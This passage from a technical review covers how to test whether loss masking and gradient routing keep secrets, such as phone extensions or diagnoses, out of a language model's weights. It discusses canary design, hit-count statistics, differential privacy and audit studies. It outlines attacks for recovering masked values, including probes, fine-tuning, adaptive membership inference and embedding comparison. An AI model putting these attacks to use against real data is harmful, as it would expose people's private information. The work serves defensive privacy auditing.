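The choice of fine-tuning data also made a large difference. Novels by Virginia Woolf worked about as well as Murakami's, while computer-generated children's stories brought back almost no long passages. Liu and colleagues think this is because Woolf's novels were probably in the pretraining data and the generated stories were not. A tester who tried only the generated stories would have wrongly concluded that the models had memorized very little.

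### Tokens that the labelling misses

A developer who masks a whole subject will almost always miss some of it. To measure the effect of such errors, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels before training. Flipping 5% of the labels would raise the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even small increases made filtering much less effective, though further increases mattered less once there were many errors.

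The developer can compensate by masking every token that might belong to the subject, but this also masks many harmless ones. Rathi and Radford tried this with loss masking at several thresholds. Stricter masks suppressed medical knowledge more but made the models somewhat worse at everything else. This decline was smaller in larger models, because they could learn the other subjects from the text that remained.

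Masking also has to start early. Masking that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than masking from the start. Before the late mask began, the model had trained on every medical token as a normal target.

Gradient routing takes a different approach to labelling errors. The developer reserves a small part of the model for the protected subject and deletes that part after training. In the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, training treats each document according to its label:

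- If the label says the document is protected, the model trains on it normally but updates only the reserved weights.
- If the label says the document is safe, training switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- If the document has no clear label, training updates all the weights.

Selective gradient masking is very different from loss masking, despite the similar name. The model trains to predict the protected text, and the protection comes from deleting the weights that learned it.

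In one test, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled to imitate a classifier's mistakes. With ordinary filtering, the model learned a good deal of Spanish from even a few missed stories. Gradient routing was less affected by the missing labels. The unlabelled stories still mainly updated the weights reserved for Spanish, because those weights had already begun to specialize in it.

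Gradient routing also resisted relearning in the Wikipedia experiment. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens, about as many as for a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. The method slowed the learning of other subjects by about 6%.

In principle, gradient routing could also address the main weakness of loss masking. When a document is labeled as protected, learning to predict the text after a secret changes only the reserved weights, which the developer later deletes. But in the Spanish experiment, all the stories updated the token embeddings, which stayed in the model. Embeddings are one place where a masked token can leave a trace, so a developer protecting particular values would have to route those updates too.

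## What test would establish that a mask is robust

A failed attack on a masked model may mean that the mask worked, or that the attack was too weak to find what the model had learned. To tell which, a tester needs an experiment whose chance level is known exactly and attacks that have already detected a leak of known size.

### Drawing the masked values at random

The tester can get an exact chance level by planting records in the training data and drawing the masked values by lottery. With 1,000 employee records and 100 possible extensions for each, the test works like this:

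1. Write the records with a gap for each extension. Fix everything else about the training run, including the order of the data, the position of the mask and the random numbers that the training program uses.
2. Give each record a list of 100 candidate extensions that all take up the same number of tokens.
3. Draw one extension from each list, with equal probability, and put it in the gap.
4. Train the model with the extensions masked.
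5. Give the attacker the model, the records with their gaps, and the lists. The attacker names one extension per record, using any method.
6. Count the hits, which are the records where the attacker named the right extension.

Write $m$ for the number of candidates, $v$ for the extension drawn for Ana, and $g$ for the attacker's guess, which can depend on the weights $\theta$ and on everything else in the training data, $R$. If the weights carry no information about the extensions, then

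$$P(g = v \mid \theta, R) = \frac{1}{m}$$

This holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. Because the tester draws each extension separately, the hits are also independent of one another even though all the records trained the same model, so one training run is enough.

The tester has to draw each record's number last, because moving or editing a record after seeing its number could leave a clue to that number in the rest of the data.

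In *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run*, Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2024) use the same kind of game to check a different privacy guarantee. They draw one of $k$ versions of each planted example, train the model once, and have an attacker guess which versions were used. To test a mask, the versions should differ only in the masked value.

### How many hits indicate a leak

With 1,000 records and 100 candidates for each, an attacker who learns nothing from the weights can expect 10 hits. Luck alone would produce 15 or more hits about 8% of the time and 16 or more just under 5%. A tester who uses the common 5% standard therefore needs at least 16 hits to claim a leak.

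The table gives the same calculation for other sizes. The last column is the true success rate at which the test would detect the leak four times out of five.

| Records | Candidates | Hits expected by chance | Hits needed | Success rate usually detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 16 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 118 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.3% |

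If an attacker gets exactly 10 hits out of 1,000, the observed success rate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 1.7%, so the attacker might still do noticeably better than chance.

Counting hits also ignores how close the wrong guesses were. Suppose the model slightly favours the true extensions, so that they move up three places on average in a list of 100. Few will reach first place, so the number of hits may hardly change. But the average rank would fall from 50.5, the value expected by chance, to 47.5, and with 1,000 records anything below about 49.0 is significant at the 5% level. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) makes a similar criticism of privacy tests that reduce each planted example's score to a yes-or-no guess, and gets stronger results by using the full scores.

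A leak may instead affect only a few records. If the model fully revealed five of the 1,000 extensions and nothing about the others, the attacker would expect about 15 hits, and the test would probably miss the leak. The attacker can avoid this by guessing only for the 20 records where the evidence looks strongest. If those include the five leaked extensions, the attacker gets at least five hits, compared with 0.2 expected by chance. The tester has to fix the number of guesses in advance. In simulations by Mahloujifar and colleagues, the evidence of leakage was strongest when attackers guessed on only a small share of the planted examples.

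Trying many attacks and reporting the best one makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent attacks, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 5% threshold by luck. To avoid this, the tester can reveal the extensions for 500 records, let the attacker use them to choose and tune a method, and count hits only on the other 500. Five hits would then be expected by chance, and the attacker would need 10 to pass the threshold. The attacker can also use the revealed records to train a probe or fine-tune the model.

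### Why real secrets make a poor test

An attacker can often guess a masked word in real text without using the weights. In *Recovering from Privacy-Preserving Masking with Large Language Models*, Vats, Liu and colleagues (2023) took a set of telephone conversations, replaced names, places and organizations with a placeholder, and had language models fill the gaps. They then trained a second model on the refilled text and measured its perplexity on intact conversations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

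The second model's perplexity was 37.3 after training on the original words, 41.7 after training on the placeholders, and 38.5 after training on text refilled with the best method. Vats and colleagues wanted plausible substitutes and did not count how often a substitute matched the original word. Still, their result shows how much the surrounding text can reveal about a missing word. If an attacker correctly named 30% of the masked towns in such a dataset, the tester couldn't tell how many of those answers came from the weights rather than the surrounding text.

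Random values, like those in a canary, remove this problem because a model can't infer them from the surrounding text. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* compares tests that randomize the training data to randomized controlled trials in medicine. The 2026 paper develops an observational alternative for already trained models, but this method must correct for differences between the texts inside and outside the training data. A developer testing a mask can avoid that correction by planting records with random values before training starts.

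### Testing values and associations separately

A mask may have to protect a value, such as a password, or an association, such as the fact that Ana has diabetes.

To test whether an attacker can recover masked values, the tester gives each record its own list of candidates, puts one in the record, and keeps the others out of the training data entirely. Any trace that distinguishes a number that was in the training data from one that wasn't will then help the attacker, including a change in the number's input embedding.

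In a test of associations, every candidate extension must appear in the training data. The tester could split the 1,000 records into ten groups of 100 and randomly assign 100 extensions within each group, one per employee. The attacker knows which extensions are in the group and has to match them to the employees. A random matching gets one right per group on average, so the expected number of hits by chance is again 10, and the attacker needs 16. Knowing that 4417 appeared in the training data doesn't help, because all the other candidates did too. The tester must not reveal any of a group's answers until the attacker has finished matching that group, since the attacker could otherwise rule out the extensions already assigned.

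A mask can pass one test and fail the other. For example, training may change the embedding of every extension the model reads without linking any of them to an employee. The attacker would then do well on the test for values but no better than chance on the test for associations.

### Checking that the attacks can find a leak

A result near 10 hits can count in favour of the mask only if the same attacks are known to work on a model that has learned the extensions. The simplest check is to train another model with the loss switched on for the extensions and everything else unchanged, and then attack it in the same way.

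The masked and unmasked models should have the same loss on the other tokens, because that loss can greatly change how well an attack works. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations that contained one-token canaries. With Qwen2.5-0.5B and the loss masked on everything before the canary, their attack identified 49.6% of the canaries in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those left out. With the loss on every token, it identified 13.2%. An unmasked model trained with a different loss on the surrounding text could therefore make an attack look much stronger or weaker than it is.

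An attack that succeeds on a completely unmasked model may still miss a small leak. To find the smallest leak the attack can detect, the tester can leave the mask off a few randomly chosen records. The table assumes that the attack always recovers an unmasked extension and reveals nothing about a masked one.

| Records left unmasked out of 1,000 | Expected hits | Chance of at least 16 hits |
|---|---|---|
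| 0 | 10 | 5% |
| 5 | 15 | 41% |
| 10 | 20 | 93% |
| 20 | 30 | 100% |

This version of the test would reliably detect labelling errors that affect 1% of the records but would often miss errors that affect 0.5%. The tester could also weaken the mask everywhere, for instance by multiplying the loss on each extension by 0.01 instead of zero, to see how much direct training the attack can detect.

Both of these checks cover only the direct route, in which the model learns to predict the extension. They don't show that an attack can detect what the model learns when the extension serves as context for later tokens. To test that, the tester needs records in which the masked value is the best clue to the text after it. One option is to follow each extension with a randomly chosen word and remove other distinctive details, so that the model can learn the word only by associating it with the extension.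 The tester can then repeat the records more often in training until the attack beats chance. If it never does, the attack or the planted records may be too weak, and the null result on the ordinary records is little evidence that the mask is robust.

The choice of canary can change the result by a factor of ten or more. In the same test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Panda and colleagues identified 4.2% of canaries made from random tokens and 49.6% of those made from new tokens the model had never seen. They argue that developers who plant only random canaries will systematically underestimate leakage. With Llama-3.2-1B, however, the attack found more of the random canaries (44.2%) than of the new-token ones (28.2%).

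New tokens suit tests of a mask's worst case, because only the planted records can change their embeddings. They are less useful for predicting what would happen to real phone numbers. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) prefers realistic synthetic canaries, because tokens from outside the vocabulary could not occur in real user data. A tester can plant both kinds and report the results separately.

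The test also needs checking. If the tester's program always listed the right extension first, an attacker could score perfectly without using the model. The tester could detect this error by running the same attack on a control model trained with newly drawn extensions. The attacker's guesses should then match the original extensions only about 10 times in 1,000.

### Attacks designed for the mask

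An attacker using a method that works on ordinary models may look in the wrong place in a masked one, for example by scoring only the masked tokens. An attacker who knows about the mask would instead score the text after the masked value, compare input embeddings before and after training, and look for errors at the edges of the masked span.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an attack can improve when it is adapted to the model it targets. A leading attack that uses a text's total loss detected almost no memorization in a language model. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues then changed the attack to account for how the losses on different tokens vary together, and it identified up to 87.5 times as many training texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Both versions targeted the same model, so the first result was a failure of the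 attack.

A similar change might help an attacker against a mask. If the true extension slightly changes the model's predictions for several later words, the pattern across those words could be easier to detect than the change in their total loss. The attacker would learn the pattern by training other models on records with known extensions, as Rossi and colleagues did with their comparison models.

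### Access and budget

A tester has to run the best available attack at each level of access. An attacker who holds the weights can also do whatever a customer can, but a particular attack on the weights may be less effective than a simple prompt, so its failure does not rule out success with less access. Activation oracles, for example, missed most of the facts that the fine-tuned models would output when prompted.

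The planted records, or canaries, may also have to change with the attacker's level of access. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who see only synthetic text written by a fine-tuned model, and found that canaries designed for attacks on the model itself worked less well. An unusual record may leave a strong trace in the weights but have little effect on the text the model normally writes.

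Privacy researchers also consider an attacker who sees the weights after every training update. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) calls this white-box access, which includes the ability to insert gradients the attacker designed. Such an attacker matters if the developer publishes intermediate checkpoints or trains the model jointly with other organizations.

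The attacker's budget includes the number of prompts, the number of known records for training a probe, the amount of fine-tuning, and the computing power for training comparison models. The tester should raise each of these in large steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and plot the number of hits. If the attacker gets 10 hits with 1,000 prompts per record, 11 with 10,000 and 9 with 100,000, there is no sign that more prompts would help. If the attacker instead gets 10, 14 and 19 hits, more prompts probably would help.

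The number of final guesses per record has to stay the same throughout. An attacker who may name ten of the 100 possible extensions would be right 10% of the time by chance, and one who may name all 100 would always be right. Counting a secret as extracted whenever it appears anywhere in a large set of outputs has the same flaw, because the probability of a chance match rises with the number of outputs.

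Even a thorough test applies only to the training settings the tester used. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly the same accuracy with different settings, and one memorized canaries far more strongly. When Panda and colleagues raised the learning rate for Llama-3.2-1B from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the share of new-token canaries that their attack identified rose from 28.2% to 54.6%. A developer who changes the learning rate, number of passes or model size should test the mask again.

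### Proofs that cover every attack

No experiment can set a limit on what every possible attack could recover. If a model's weights contained the extensions in encrypted form, for example, an attacker with the key would score 100%, while all others would score at chance. Ordinary training is unlikely to encrypt anything, but the example shows why failed attacks, however many, don't prove that a mask is robust. Two kinds of mathematical argument can provide a proof.

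One way to establish that a mask is robust is to use the earlier proof that the weights are independent of a value that no counted prediction uses as its target or context. When a mask meets this condition, an attacker with any level of access and any budget succeeds with probability exactly $1/m$, even after seeing every update.

A developer can check for violations by computing the gradient of the loss twice for each protected record, using the same weights, once with the real value and once with another of the same length. The loss should cover the whole window, including any other documents packed into it. If the program always performs its calculations in the same order, the two gradients should match exactly. A difference means that the value can affect the weights. This check would catch a misaligned mask or an unmasked end-of-text token, but it would miss an unmasked copy in another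 window unless the developer changed that copy too.

If the gradients differ, the developer can mask the tokens after the value as well, move the value to the end of the record, or remove it. Removal can raise perplexity. In experiments by Vats and colleagues, replacing 1.7% of the words with placeholders and dropping the loss on them raised perplexity from 37.3 to 41.6, and replacing 12.5% raised it to 109.4. With plausible substitutes instead of placeholders, perplexity rose only to 38.5 and 65.3. A substitute doesn't weaken the proof if the program that picks it never uses the original value.

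### Differential privacy

Differential privacy allows the value to influence training but limits how much any one person's data can change the result. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023), Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski give the standard definition. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them also includes a particular person's data. A training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

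$$P[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(x') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, such as 0.00001.

This definition leads to a limit on the randomized-value test. Take "the attacker names Ana's extension" as the outcome. If the model had trained without Ana's record, the attacker would succeed with probability $1/m$. Adding the record can multiply this by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from $\delta$:

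$$P(g = v) \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{m} + \delta$$

The table shows this limit without $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Limit with 100 candidates | Limit with 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.074% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.55% |
| 8 | None | 30% |

At $\varepsilon = 4$, the guarantee is useful for a random four-digit code but weak for a diagnosis from a list of 100. It also weakens when several records contain the same value. If each record has its own guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ and Ana's extension appears in five of them, the factor becomes $e^5$, or about 148, and the limit with 10,000 candidates is about 1.5%.

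Developers usually achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. At each step, DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for every example in a random batch, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum before updating the weights. Loss masking still lets a masked value affect training as context for later tokens. If each record is one example, the example's gradient includes this effect, so the privacy guarantee covers it and would hold even without the mask.

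The main drawback of differential privacy is a less capable model. Carlini and colleagues found that it was the only defence they tried that completely eliminated memorization, but it made the model somewhat less useful. In a test by Panda and colleagues on a dataset of conversations, training with $\varepsilon = 4$ raised perplexity from 16.1 to 22.5. The mathematics model that Zhang and colleagues trained with differential privacy lost most of its accuracy.

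### What a privacy audit can add

A mathematical proof gives an upper limit on $\varepsilon$, while a privacy audit gives a lower limit by attacking the trained model and calculating how large $\varepsilon$ must be to explain the attacker's success.

Audits used to require hundreds of training runs. Steinke and colleagues reduced this to one by planting many canaries at once. They flip a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, train the model, and have the auditor guess how each coin landed. The auditor can skip any canary. Ignoring $\delta$, if the algorithm satisfies the guarantee, the auditor can't do better than someone whose guesses are each right with probability

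$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}$$

This is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 98% for $\varepsilon = 4$. An auditor who gets 85 out of 100 guesses right can conclude with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 1.25.

In an experiment on an image classifier, Steinke and colleagues showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 1.8, while the proven upper limit was 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), a survey, calls their method's limits loose. *UniAud* (2025) notes that one-run audits lose power as the number of planted examples grows, but in simulations, Mahloujifar and colleagues' limits kept improving as more were added.

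The number of guesses also limits what an audit can show. Panda and colleagues used 100 guesses. They calculated that even if every guess were correct, as it would be for a model that leaked every canary, the audit would show only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.99, with 99% confidence.

A low audit result may mean that the canaries were poorly chosen. Panda and colleagues trained GPT-2 with a proven limit of $\varepsilon = 4$ and audited it in four settings. The average lower limit on $\varepsilon$ was 0.09 with random canaries and 0.97 with new-token canaries. Anyone who saw only the first number might have thought that the training leaked almost nothing, but the proof would still have limited the leakage. A loss mask has no such proof unless it meets the independence condition, and without one, a low audit result puts no upper limit on the true leakage.

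Audits are better at disproving a privacy claim than at proving one. If the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ from the attack is higher than the upper bound from the proof, the proof or the program contains an error. The same applies to a developer's claim that a mask meets the independence condition, which amounts to claiming $\varepsilon = 0$ for changes to the masked value. 16 hits out of 1,000 would be evidence against that claim, and 40 would be overwhelming evidence.

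Most audits test whether an example was in the training data. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that inferring membership is easier than reconstructing the example, since the attacker needs to guess only one bit. Successful inference doesn't show that the model learned the masked tokens, so the randomized-value test suits a mask better.

### How the published studies compare

No published masking study has run the full randomized-value test. Schwarzschild and colleagues came closest, but the responses in their training data repeated the random codes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not try to recover their invented patient identifiers.

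Most of the studies compared masked and unmasked models. Hans and colleagues also weakened their mask in known steps, by masking fewer tokens, and used beam search to get past the masked tokens. Rathi and Radford added labelling errors and started masking late. Only Rathi and Radford increased the attack budget until the attack succeeded.

In the table, "detected without the mask" means the same attack or measurement gave a clear result on a model trained without the mask. "Larger budgets" refers only to attacks on masked models.

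| Study | Random values | Detected without the mask | Weakened mask | Attack designed for the mask | Access tested | Larger budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosireddy and Lucas | No | Yes | No | No | Text | No |
| Hans and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Text, probabilities | No |
| *Positional Fragility in LLMs* | No | Yes | No | No | Text | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Text, control of the base model | No |
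| Furukawa and Oprea | No | Yes | No | No | Text, contributed data | No |
| Barbero and colleagues (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | No | No | No | No | Text, probabilities | No |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Yes, but repeated in responses | Yes | No | No | Text, probabilities | No |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (masked prompts) | Partly | No | No | No | Probabilities | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Text, activations | No |
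| Rathi and Radford | No | Yes | Yes | No | Text, activations, fine-tuning | Yes |
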